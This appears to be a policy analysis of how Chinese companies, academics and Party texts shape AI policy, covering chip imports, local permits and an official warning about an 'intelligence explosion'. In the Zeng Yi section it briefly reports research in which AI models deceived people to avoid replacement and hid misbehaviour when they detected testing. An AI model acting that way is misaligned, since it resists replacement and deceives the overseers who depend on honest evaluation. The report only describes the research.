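China's leaders sometimes meet executives. On 20 January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, to a symposium on the government's draft annual work report. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous abroad, the same day, so Li's staff must have chosen Liang before the worldwide excitement. On 17 February Xi held a symposium with private entrepreneurs. The heads of Huawei, Xiaomi and the robot maker Unitree were among the speakers, and Liang attended, as did Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and Tencent's head, Pony Ma.

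These meetings gave executives access to top leaders, but there is little evidence that they changed AI policy. The March 2025 work report promised to continue AI+, which the government had announced a year earlier, so Liang cannot have given Li the idea. The February symposium probably mattered more as a public signal to officials and investors that the leadership again approved of private technology companies.

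Executives also use their seats in the two national assemblies to propose policy. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, proposed in the CPPCC in 2022 that the government speed up the commercial use of driverless cars, a business in which Baidu had invested heavily. Pony Ma submitted more than 50 proposals as an NPC deputy, many of them on the digital economy. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) presents both men as examples of executives who shape regulation. It shows what they asked for, but not whether any ministry changed a rule in response.

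Much of the lobbying is less visible. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose members include Chinese and foreign companies, regularly sends officials reports on what the industry needs and which rules worry it. Companies also lobby on their own. They can comment on a ministry's published draft rules, but Qiao-Franco and van Beek think the private discussions before final approval are critical to the outcome.

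Some companies have a more permanent place in the system. In October 2023 Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, CNCERT and two state-backed laboratories helped to launch a committee on AI security governance under the CAC. By 2025 it had members from 58 organisations. SenseTime, a facial recognition company, represents the makers of computer vision systems in national work on AI standards, and iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei also have committee seats. An engineer on such a committee can argue for a test that their company's product already passes. That could help the company more than a speech in the CPPCC, but outsiders rarely learn who proposed which clause.

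### Local governments

Companies probably have the most bargaining power with cities and provinces. Local officials advance their careers partly by producing growth and new technology, and a large AI company can choose where to invest. Cities therefore compete for these companies by offering money and permissive rules. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 500 million yuan (about US$69 million) a year for research and the training of AI models.

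A city can approve a new service before national law fully covers it. In 2022 Wuhan became one of the first Chinese cities to let Baidu's driverless taxis carry paying passengers on public roads, although China had no national law on who was liable for an accident. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there, and that year one hit a pedestrian, which prompted new questions about safety and insurance. Baidu's Robin Li had asked the central government for help with driverless cars in March 2022, five months before the company received its first permits for fully driverless service. The city's wish to attract Baidu explains the permits better than his proposal does.

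Local permission can also come before national policy. The delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021, and the national aviation regulator approved its service in 2023. The online retailer JD.com signed an agreement with Shaanxi province in 2015 and began testing delivery drones there in 2017. In 2018 the regulator put JD.com in charge of a national pilot project in Shaanxi. Cheng and Lim describe this as making national what the province had already established. By then JD.com had a working service and the province's support, which put it in a stronger position than a written proposal would have.

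Companies also cultivate officials. Cheng and Lim cite a study by Hanming Fang and colleagues, who examined 6,541 annual observations of Chinese firms from 2007 to 2018. Firms spent more on entertainment and donations when the local leadership changed, presumably to win over the new officials. The study covers firms in general and does not examine AI companies separately.

Support from a local government gives a company little protection from the central government. A mayor can grant a permit or a subsidy, but cannot exempt a chatbot from the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules or let a company import a chip that Beijing has stopped at customs.

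### The crackdown of 2020–2022 and the reassessment after ChatGPT

In October 2020 Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Days later the authorities stopped what would have been the world's largest share offering, by his financial technology company, Ant Group. The competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about US$2.8 billion) in April 2021, and the CAC opened its review of DiDi that July. The same month the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of TAL Education's business.

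MOST had named two of these companies "national champions" in AI, Alibaba Cloud in 2017 and TAL in 2019, the latter for its work on AI in education. The title brought them state support, but it did not protect their owners when the leadership decided that private companies had too much power over finance, data or family life. The affected companies had money, famous founders and, in several cases, seats in the national assemblies. If they lobbied against these measures, they failed to prevent them.

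The leadership then changed course. According to Sheehan, the alarm over ChatGPT that apparently gave the NDRC its coordinating role also led it to reconsider the balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them. This change is the best evidence that companies have leverage over the central government. China could not catch up in AI without the companies that had the engineers, data and computing power, and most of those companies were private.

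ChatGPT probably strengthened a change that had already begun for economic reasons. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release and while China's economy was weak, the Politburo promised to finish its campaign against the internet platforms and support their healthy development. No company's proposal is known to have persuaded the leaders in either case. They eased the pressure because they needed the companies to succeed, and they could apply it again if their priorities changed.

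### Who may buy Nvidia's chips?

The clearest recent test of company influence concerns chips from Nvidia, the American company whose processors most AI developers use for training. Chinese developers want as many as they can get. The party-state also wants strong Chinese models, but it has spent years trying to build a chip industry that does not depend on the United States, and imported chips take sales from Chinese chipmakers.

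In 2025, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, even though they wanted it. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could sell in China under American export controls. Washington blocked those sales in April and allowed them again in July. The CAC then summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials asked Chinese companies to explain why they needed it.

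The H200 was harder to refuse, because it is about six times as powerful as the H20. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China. Chinese customs officers at first told agents that it could not enter the country. In late January, unnamed sources told Reuters that Beijing had approved the purchase of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with the conditions still under negotiation, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Κίνα ενέκρινε τις αγορές των τσιπ H200 της Nvidia*. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips. Officials had told them in meetings to buy only when necessary, and had discussed making them buy a fixed share of Chinese chips with each order.

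Months later, Nvidia had still delivered no H200 chips. By May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Reuters attributed the guidance to unspecified changes on the American side. Chinese officials reportedly also feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through US territory so that Washington could collect its 25 percent share of the sales.

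In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some Nvidia H200s after all, if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) put the likely total at under 200,000. Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) said this was less than half the number the companies had requested.

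By mid-August, the first deliveries had brought ByteDance and Tencent about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Together that was about 5 percent of the number Beijing had reportedly approved in January, and 1 percent of the orders. The NDRC had to approve each purchase. By then the United States would allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing wanted most of those to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) also reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Companies could use some in Hong Kong, where electricity and data-centre space are limited.

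Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, and the January report shows how misleading an "approval" can be when officials are still negotiating the terms. But the reports agree that officials consulted companies and made them justify their needs. They also agree that the companies got Beijing to reopen the question, then received a small part of what they had asked for.

It is less clear that the companies' arguments changed the decision. The Straits Times wrote that soaring demand for processors helped to persuade the authorities. In *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, Goel explained that Chinese companies increasingly run finished models on Chinese chips but still mostly need Nvidia's to train new ones, and that regulators wanted the leading developers to keep up with American models. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) similarly thought Beijing meant to "temporarily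 ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. By these accounts, the companies' requests succeeded to the extent that they served the state's own aim.

The difference between the two chips supports this reading. By early 2026 Huawei and others made chips that could compete with the H20, so China lost little by discouraging its purchase, but they had nothing close to the H200. If this reading is right, the quality of Chinese chips may predict Beijing's next decision better than the strength of the companies' lobbying, and a good new training chip from Huawei would make Beijing less willing to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's.

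The case also shows that Chinese companies do not all want the same thing. ByteDance needs chips, Huawei sells them, and Alibaba does both. A strict limit on chip imports therefore hurts some companies and helps others, and an analyst who treats it as proof that the industry has little influence may be overlooking successful lobbying by a chipmaker.

### Do companies count for less than academics?

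The history of China's first AI regulations and of the official texts on loss of control provides some evidence that companies influence policy, but how much they do depends on when advice can matter.

| Point of influence | Academics | Companies | Who seems to count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a problem exists | Early warnings about loss of control; research on delivery riders | Products that alarmed or impressed the leadership, such as Toutiao and DeepSeek; shortage of training chips | Companies, mostly through what they build |
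| Choosing an approach | Asked for a safety institute and got an association; still waiting for an AI law | Failed to get lenient deepfake rules; got a small quota of H200s | Neither group clearly; state goals set the limits |
| Drafting the text | Helped write CAC rules; issued the 2021 ethical norms | Supplied a term for the deepfake rules; help write technical standards | Academics for regulations; probably companies for some standards |
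| Carrying out the policy | Little visible role, except for laboratories that design tests | Local permits, subsidies and chip purchases | Companies |

The evidence behind the table is better for professors than for companies. Professors publish their proposals and are often glad to describe their part in a regulation. Companies lobby in private, and would have little reason to publicize it if they persuaded the CAC to drop a clause. The public record therefore probably makes academics look more influential, relative to companies, than they are. For example, the 2023 changes to the generative AI rules suited companies very well, but outsiders don't know who asked for them.

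Another, more general argument that companies matter most is that they know things regulators need to know. Engineers at Alibaba or DeepSeek can say what testing a model would cost and whether the test would work, which a law professor who suggests testing may not know. Regulators who ignore companies risk writing requirements that nobody can meet, as the CAC did in its first draft on generative AI. But university scientists and state laboratories can supply much of the same knowledge, and have less obvious reasons to exaggerate the cost.

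The state has also invested in some of these companies, though less than outsiders often assume. Cheng and Lim studied 15 national champions in AI and found that state shareholders owned 6 percent on average and had no stake in ten of them. Owning shares gives the state a reason to want a company to prosper, but it can also give the state influence over the company. A fund controlled by the CAC, which also regulates these companies, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Such "golden shares", often only 1 percent, can bring a seat on the board and a veto over major decisions.

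Government purchases create a similar mutual dependence. Police forces and city governments need AI products, and a supplier that knows their systems is hard to replace. But the contracts that Cheng and Lim examined strongly favour the buyer. Yitu, a facial recognition company, had to hand over the source code it wrote for a railway police bureau, keep no copy, and delete the bureau's data. Huawei agreed to pay a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value if it failed to return or destroy the data from a cloud project for Sichuan province. A company with great power over its customer would probably have refused such terms. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that informal deals could exist behind the written contracts.

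The strongest argument that companies influence policy is that their success changes what leaders believe is possible. Qiao-Franco and van Beek found that before 2022 many Chinese scholars thought China was level with the United States in AI. After ChatGPT, they began to call China a "world leading follower". DeepSeek's models then restored some confidence. They showed, more convincingly than any professor's report could have, that a Chinese company could compete with far less computing power. Leaders who believe China can catch up have more reason to fund AI, and perhaps less reason to accept limits on it, than leaders who think it can't.

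DeepSeek's success influenced policy without Liang having to lobby anyone, but a company cannot direct this kind of influence. The same success could have persuaded officials either that Chinese developers needed more American chips or that they could manage without them.

Present evidence suggests that companies have less influence than academics on the drafting of regulations and the discussion of extreme risks. This is probably not true of computing power, industrial support, local permits and some technical standards. Neither group appears to have changed the Party's position on political control of content at all.

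### Professors with companies, and laboratories that build models

The comparison also assumes that each adviser is either an academic or a businessman, but in Chinese AI they are often both. Tang Jie of Tsinghua is the best example. He co-founded Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, which grew out of his research group at the university in 2019. At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state laboratory, he led work on Wu Dao, a very large model presented in 2021. If Tang tells officials that China needs more public computing power, he is giving a scientist's opinion on a subject he knows well, but he is also asking for something that would help his university, the academy and his own company.

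The US government put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so the company also has a direct interest in Chinese policy on American technology. Tang's advice could still be right, and it might be better than that of a professor who has never trained a large model. But whether an analyst counts him as an academic or an executive affects how much influence the analyst attributes to each group.

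Other companies have similar origins. Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, founded SenseTime. The founders of Megvii, another facial recognition company, had studied in Andrew Yao's special computer science class at Tsinghua. Through such ties, executives can reach famous scientists whom officials trust, and scientists can learn what companies are doing. The ties don't prove that a former student's company affects what Yao says about AI risk, and a company would be unlikely to ask for his public warnings about human extinction.

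The Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Lab are state laboratories that develop their own models, as companies do, but depend on government support. Both helped to launch the CAC's committee with Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. The Shanghai AI Lab also co-wrote the voluntary template for frontier safety policies. Because its researchers build the systems to be tested, they understand the tests they propose, but they also have an interest in tests that their own models can pass.

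When such a laboratory's proposal becomes policy, it is more useful to ask who pays for the adviser's work and who would gain from the proposal than to count it as a victory for academics over companies. A forecaster can learn more about a policy's merits from an adviser's recommendation when it goes against the interests of the adviser's own company or laboratory.

### What developers publish about the risks of their models

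Companies have been much less active in public on extreme risks than on chips or subsidies. In the voluntary pledge of December 2024, Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance and others promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. But one survey of thirteen Chinese developers reportedly found that only three had published risk evaluations.

The survey's figure measures what companies disclose, and some may test more than they publish. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly checked whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not release the results. A company may fear that a frank report would draw regulators' attention, help criminals or embarrass it with customers. It can also share information privately with the CAC during the assessment that many services must pass before launch. The other ten developers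 in the survey may therefore include some that ran serious tests and some that ran none.

Companies that don't publish their safety test results limit what industry contributes to safety policy. Scholars and standard-setters have to rely instead on foreign research or on tests by other Chinese institutions. In November 2025, for example, CAICT tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. It rated two as high risk, partly out of concern that people without expertise could use such models to produce complete attack code.

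Companies also seem to have followed more than led on safety, since they made even their pledge through a state-backed industry alliance. If regulators required them to publish their evaluations, companies would have a strong reason to argue over the rule's cost and details, such as which abilities to test and how much to reveal. Their influence on safety policy could then grow quickly.

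## How far does a public Chinese text speak for the leadership?

Chinese developers publish so little about extreme risks that outsiders judge Chinese thinking mostly from speeches, official documents, Party newspapers and scholars' remarks. Only a few of these come from the leadership. In mid-November 2026, for example, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") warned that AI could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slower AI development. Party editors evidently considered the warning fit for officials to read, but that is not enough to show that Xi or the rest of the Politburo shares the concern.

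### A ranking by authority

Beijing publishes no guide to how much weight each kind of text carries. The ranking below is therefore a judgment, based on who had to approve a text and what an official risks by ignoring it.

| Kind of text, from most to least authoritative | Whose view it gives | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches, including those *Qiushi* prints, and readouts of meetings he chairs | Xi's, and by extension the leadership's | Study session of April 2025; Shanghai speech of July 2026 |
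| Central Committee and State Council documents | The Party leadership's or the cabinet's | Central Committee decision of July 2024; AI+ |
| Ministry rules | The ministries that signed | Generative AI measures of 2023 |
| Editorial pieces in *Qiushi* and the *People's Daily* | The Party's editors, within the leadership's policy | *Qiushi* commentary of July 2026 on technology as a tool |
| Ministers' signed articles | The minister's, and usually the ministry's | Security minister's article of September 2026 |
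| Standards documents | The committee's and its regulator's | TC260's safety framework |
| State think tank reports | The institute's, often close to its parent ministry's | CAICT's papers |
| Outside contributors in Party media | The author's, with the editors' permission | Zeng Yi's interview of January 2026 |
| *Global Times* editorials | The newspaper's | Commentary of November 2026 on American fears |
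| Scholars' own statements | The scholar's | Andrew Yao's warning of 2024 about elimination |

Xi's words rank above other texts because officials have to study and quote them, but they are often very general. His statement that AI should always remain under human control could justify a strict licensing law or a single line in a company handbook. Official readouts of meetings also omit a lot. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs noted in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), so it is hard to tell what Xi thinks he accepted.

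Many more people work on a Central Committee decision than on a speech, and the decision guides the whole Party for years. State Council documents assign tasks to particular ministries. Ministry rules have less political weight, but regulators can punish a company that breaks them. The CAC's rules are therefore a better guide than Xi's speeches to what a company must do next month.

It is hard to say how far *Qiushi* speaks for the leadership because its articles differ so much in authority. The Central Committee publishes the journal, mainly for Party officials. A text by Xi carries his full authority. An editorial, signed by the editorial department or with a pen name, gives a position that the editors expect officials to take seriously. When a professor writes under their own name, the editors have accepted the article, but the argument is still the professor's. Similarly, the *People's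 Daily*'s own editorials carry more authority than the essays it invites.

The middle rows of the table are the least certain. A minister's article may explain a decision the leadership has already made, or it may be a bid for a larger role. The head of an intelligence service, in particular, is likely to write about foreign enemies. Standards have little political weight, but TC260's framework explains in more detail than any speech by Xi how people might lose control of AI.

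The *Global Times* is a nationalist newspaper run by the Party, but its editorials rank low in authority. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the China podcast *Sinica*, called it "semi-official" in The Big Picture's *Chips, spies and a lame duck*, and said it often plays bad cop to the Foreign Ministry's good cop. When American media reported spying allegations connected with Nvidia in 2026, the ministry denied that Beijing was involved and left speculation about motives to the newspaper. An editorial may therefore show what some officials would like to say, but Beijing can easily disown it.

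Scholars' own statements come last because they cannot speak for the leadership, but they are often the earliest sign of a new idea. They are worth reading because, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues, scientists help to shape the debate from which policy comes, so their comments give clues to what may happen.

### *Qiushi*'s warning of an "intelligence explosion"

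jacquesthibs reports that a few days before Xi met Trump, *Qiushi* warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Western researchers use the phrase to mean AI improving itself, with each improvement making the next one faster.

*Qiushi*'s phrase is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). *Zhineng* means intelligence, and *baofa* describes a volcano erupting or a war breaking out. The usual Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" instead uses *baozha*, which describes a bomb exploding. Some Chinese readers take *Qiushi*'s phrase more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean just a sudden jump in ability. That reading makes the mechanism vaguer but doesn't change the warning about human survival.

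Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival, to appear in an outlet as authoritative as *Qiushi*. TC260 had already written of a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website had warned of AI "breaking loose" and threatening human survival, according to a Reuters report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. Those texts were mostly for people who work on AI or regulate it. *Qiushi* presented the danger to Party officials of every kind, many of whom would never read a standards document.

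Alternatively, the journal may have given its own view, and policy may not have changed. An earlier *Qiushi* commentary, "Let technology forever remain a tool of humans", supports this reading. It was published on 15 July 2026 under the pen name Wen Ping. In Sinocism's edited translation, Wen Ping cites Marx and insists that AI, however complex the model, remains "materialized labor and an extension of human intellect". Wen Ping worries that people will stop judging for themselves, that workers will become appendages of data labelling, and that nobody will be able to tell real images from false ones. The proposed remedies include laws, ethics reviews and public education. Wen Ping does not mention extinction or AI with goals of its own.

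The two articles are hard to reconcile, because a tool has no goals. The editors may have changed their minds in those four months, after a summer of AI incidents. Or *Qiushi* may print different views on a question that the leadership has not settled. The second explanation requires less guesswork, and if it is right, neither article alone can serve as "the Party's view" of AI.

The byline and the column matter more here than the wording. If the journal's editorial department signed the November article, officials should expect to hear the warning again, but if a scientist or philosopher wrote it, the editors only let an outsider make the case. A reader who does not know who wrote it can more safely assume that the Party permits this view, and perhaps encourages it.

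The timing is weak evidence that the article was meant to prepare officials for an agreement with Trump. *Qiushi* appears twice a month, so its mid-November issue would have come out a few days before the summit anyway.

We would have much better evidence of a change if Xi used the phrase or the Central Committee put it in a decision. Chinese officials choose political phrases carefully and repeat them, so a new one seldom reaches a leader's speech by accident. Other Party media had not clearly taken up the warning by late November. In Global Times, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* ridiculed an American prediction that China would soon panic about AI. The commentator described the Chinese debate as clear-eyed and repeated the standard demand for AI to be "secure and controllable".

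### Zeng Yi's interview in the *People's Daily*

Ten months earlier, the scientist Zeng Yi had given a more detailed warning in the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*. The interview appeared on page 7 on 9 January 2026, in a series in which one of the paper's commentators talks to a guest. The commentator, Peng Fei, began with an October 2025 international statement that called for a pause in developing superintelligence, and asked why so many people had signed it.

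Zeng described artificial general intelligence as a tool with broad uses. He said superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and might be conscious. He cited research in which current models used deception when they faced replacement and hid misbehaviour when they detected that they were being tested. He said the core risks were loss of control and failed alignment, meaning that an AI's goals do not match human values.

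Zeng also doubted that developers could solve the problem with their present methods. He thought reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer, would probably not work on a superintelligence. He hoped such a system could develop empathy and altruism of its own. He recommended slowing down a little and making AI safe first, because haste could lead humanity into a danger from which it would never recover.

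Zeng went further on policy than *Qiushi* did in November, but with less authority. He had signed a statement about human extinction in 2023, long before the interview, so the opinion was clearly his own. An interview also allows a Party newspaper to publish an idea without adopting it. Still, Peng took an active part in the discussion. He raised the optimistic argument that people had always learned to manage new technologies, and after Zeng's reply he called the subject urgent.

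It is less clear whom Zeng wanted to slow down. Peng complained that some developed countries had "the accelerator pressed to the floor". Zeng answered that all countries, especially developed ones with advanced technology, had a duty to prevent reckless development. China calls itself a developing country, so a Chinese reader could take much of this as advice to the United States. Zeng named no country in his last sentence, which could apply to China too, but he did not ask Beijing to delay any Chinese project.

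China Daily published a shorter English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), on 12 February, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. The editors cut the research on deceptive models, the sentence that named the core risks, and Peng's questions, including the remark about the accelerator. They also dropped the word "developed", so the duty to prevent reckless development fell on "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China. An analyst who read only the English version would find a milder account of the danger and a fairer division of responsibility. The editors may have made the cuts only to save space.

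### Translation, audience and silence

Translation into English can also narrow the meaning of *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. Zeng praised China for emphasising *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), a standard official phrase that China Daily translated as "the coordination of development and safety". Wen Ping quoted Xi using the same phrase in July, and Sinocism translated it as "coordinate development and security". Readers might take the first translation to mean that China is weighing economic growth against AI accidents, and the second to mean growth against foreign threats. Xi's use of *anquan* is broad enough to include both accidents and foreign threats.

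Overlooking a text's intended audience can mislead a reader as much as translation can. In September 2026 Beijing dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" at almost the same time as its security minister published his own warning, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. Officials may have meant both statements, because some American executives combined their warnings with calls to keep China behind. The Chinese public could also read about the American fears that month, when a Chinese news site carried a *Global Times* report, translated by Cowhig, on Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Someone who followed only China's statements to foreigners would have missed that report.

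Silence is even harder to interpret. Intelligence Online's *Le PCC musèle ses troupes pour aveugler les Américains* (2026) reported in August that Beijing had imposed stricter discipline on what officials, universities and financial bodies communicated before Xi's trip to the United States, to avoid giving Washington any clues. If this single report is right, a lack of public disagreement that summer is weak evidence of what Chinese experts thought.

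Experts may also censor themselves without being ordered to. A scholar who considers China's AI programme reckless has an obvious reason to keep quiet. But a scholar who thinks losing control of AI is science fiction may have one too, now that Xi has spoken publicly about human control. Self-censorship can therefore make experts look less or more worried than they are.

The most important arguments may also stay in internal references or private meetings, leaving outsiders with rumours. When the Party put Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, under investigation in 2026, it gave no details of his alleged misconduct. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping’s purges unnerve officials and puzzle everyone else* found that almost every explanation had an opposing one. Chen had promoted investment in AI early, but some people said Xi was disappointed that Shanghai's companies were still far from breakthroughs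 in advanced chips. Outsiders could build theories about AI policy from such stories but could not check them.

Analysts add their own mistakes when they quote only what fits their views. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans who fear losing to China overreact to selective evidence that seems to confirm their fear. She finds that they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as representative. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and overstate how far China shares their concerns. The China Media Project criticised Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Either side could quote Zeng's interview selectively, one using his wish to slow down and the other his words about developed countries.

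Many people who rely on such claims know little about China. Thompson wrote in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that he kept meeting people in the AI industry who said they were not China experts and then defended a strategy that depended on what China would do.

### Is the talk of safety a ritual?

Sceptics suspect that Chinese officials talk about AI safety because Xi does, because it makes a good impression abroad, and because "safety" covers censorship. The China Media Project tested the last point in July 2025 by asking three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchanges. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek produced stock statements about the government's work for ethnic minorities and named no programmes. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, but its model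 also denied that Taiwan had gone through a "democratization process".

The test is good evidence that political control affects Chinese products. It cannot show whether officials also worry about losing control of AI, because a government can censor chatbots whether or not it has that worry.

The warnings about AI seem to be more than a ritual for foreigners. If that were their only purpose, they should be stronger in English than in Chinese, but Zeng's interview was stronger in Chinese, and *Qiushi* is written for Party officials. Officials who didn't take the risks seriously would also have little reason to write anything as specific as TC260's scenarios and shutdown proposals, or to start drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents.

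The sceptics have a better case when they ask whether the concern has constrained anyone. The main assessment for chatbots still does not cover loss of control. Chinese developers also talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Such work could lead to the intelligence explosion *Qiushi* warned about. The two companies apparently did not expect trouble for discussing it, which suggests that the warning had not yet become an instruction.

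If a regulator delayed a Chinese model because its developer could not show how to stop the model, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics. Without such a case, "ritual" is a fair word for much of the general language in speeches, but too harsh for TC260's detailed work.

Other critics accept that Beijing is sincere but think it mainly fears something else. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. The security minister's article fits this view. According to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and foreign rivals.

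Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, says in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) that he expects Beijing to treat AI safety as a matter of rivalry and never to give up political security or control over its data for an international agreement. The minister's article cannot support a claim that strong, because an intelligence chief does not speak for the whole leadership. But Gao's claim is easier to test than one about sincerity, because he would be at least partly wrong if Beijing let foreign experts inspect its most advanced models.

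## What do officials and advisers say about competition with the United States?

Henry Gao predicts that Beijing will treat AI safety as a matter of rivalry with the United States. Most Chinese officials and advisers who publish on that rivalry think China is slightly behind in models, well behind in advanced chips, and strong at using AI in industry. They want China to compete by spreading cheap, open models through its factories and foreign markets. Their texts are better evidence that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology than that it is racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI). But some Chinese companies and local governments openly pursue AGI, and public texts would not reveal a secret programme.

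### Yu Xiaohui on catching up

Yu Xiaohui is president and deputy Party secretary of CAICT, the MIIT think tank. In May 2026 he published a signed article in *Qiushi*, "Accurately grasp the frontiers and competitive landscape of AI". Because of his position, the article is a fair guide to what MIIT is considering.

Yu is optimistic because the technology is advancing quickly. He cites CAICT's finding that since 2024 the time between versions of the best models has shrunk from months to weeks. He writes that leading Chinese companies and research teams can often match or overtake their rivals on key technologies within one or two release cycles. If so, an American lead on a particular technique would not last long.

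But American developers are speeding up too, so a follower could stay one cycle behind indefinitely. Yu also describes AI as moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". If AI does more of the work of improving AI, the country with the best models might pull further ahead. *Qiushi* warned about this process six months later, but Yu presents it as a reason for confidence.

He accepts that more computing power and data still produce better models, but thinks each addition now brings a smaller gain. He therefore thinks developers who use their chips efficiently, such as DeepSeek, can compete with richer ones. He adds that the price of running mainstream models has fallen by 99 percent in three years, which has led people to use them far more. That growth in use weakens the case that efficiency solves China's chip shortage, because the country may need more chips in total even if each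 task needs fewer.

Yu expects industry to be China's main advantage. China has every category of manufacturing in the UN's classification, so its factories need many kinds of specialised AI. As factories use it, they produce data that can help developers improve the models. He also quotes the Central Committee's instruction to seize the "commanding heights" in industrial applications of AI.

### The *Qiushi* and CCID survey

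*Qiushi*'s economics desk and CCID, the MIIT institute that joined CnAISDA, had published a more confident survey on 30 April. In it, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) wrote that China was moving from "running alongside" the leaders to leading. Because the journal's own staff took part, the survey probably reflects the editors' view more closely than Yu's article does.

The survey emphasises open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Chinese models accounted for 17.1 percent of worldwide downloads in 2025 and for eight of the ten best-ranked open models. Guo and colleagues claim that DeepSeek-V4 performs about as well as the top foreign models and costs developers less than 1 percent as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They also count 42 computing clusters with at least ten thousand chips each.

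They argue that the country with the most uses for AI, and the most feedback from industry, will set the standards for how others use it. At a heavy-equipment maker in Shandong, they found an AI system that had cut the time for a new product's process design from weeks to under 72 hours and raised the share of good products by five percentage points.

Several of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A ranking of open models leaves out most of the best American systems, which are closed. Measures of openness also vary widely. Caixin Global's *The US-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026) puts Chinese models' share of the world's open-source market at over 60 percent. As evidence on applications, the survey cites a figure of 68.6 percent for computer control of key processes in major industries, but a factory can use computer-controlled machines without AI.

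Miao Wei, a former MIIT minister who now sits on the CPPCC's Standing Committee, was more careful about this in the *People's Daily* in March. As translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026), he counts more than 43,000 "intelligent factories" but says most concentrate on automated equipment and industrial software. He concludes that their use of AI needs to go deeper, which a single impressive factory in Shandong does not contradict.

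### How far behind is China?

Miao's comparison of spending is also less favorable to China. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about US$650 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, while leading Chinese AI companies generally spent around 100 billion yuan (about US$14 billion) in 2025. The national AI investment fund totals 60 billion yuan. Miao also says that Nvidia and other American companies still firmly control the most advanced chips and development tools.

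Chinese experts differ on the gap between Chinese and American models. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who co-founded Zhipu, told a meeting in Beijing that it "may be widening", according to Egypt Independent. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described similar caution in January. By contrast, Shen Yujing and Dong Jimeng (2026), of Renmin University's Chongyang Institute, wrote in August that the two countries were now level, citing a gap of 2.7 percent between the best models.

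That figure comes from Stanford's AI Index, which, according to Fudan University, compared an Anthropic model with a Chinese one in March 2026. The comparison used Arena, a benchmark in which users choose between two models' answers. Users can rate two models almost equally even when one is much better at difficult research or programming. By August the comparison was five months old, a long time at the pace Yu describes.

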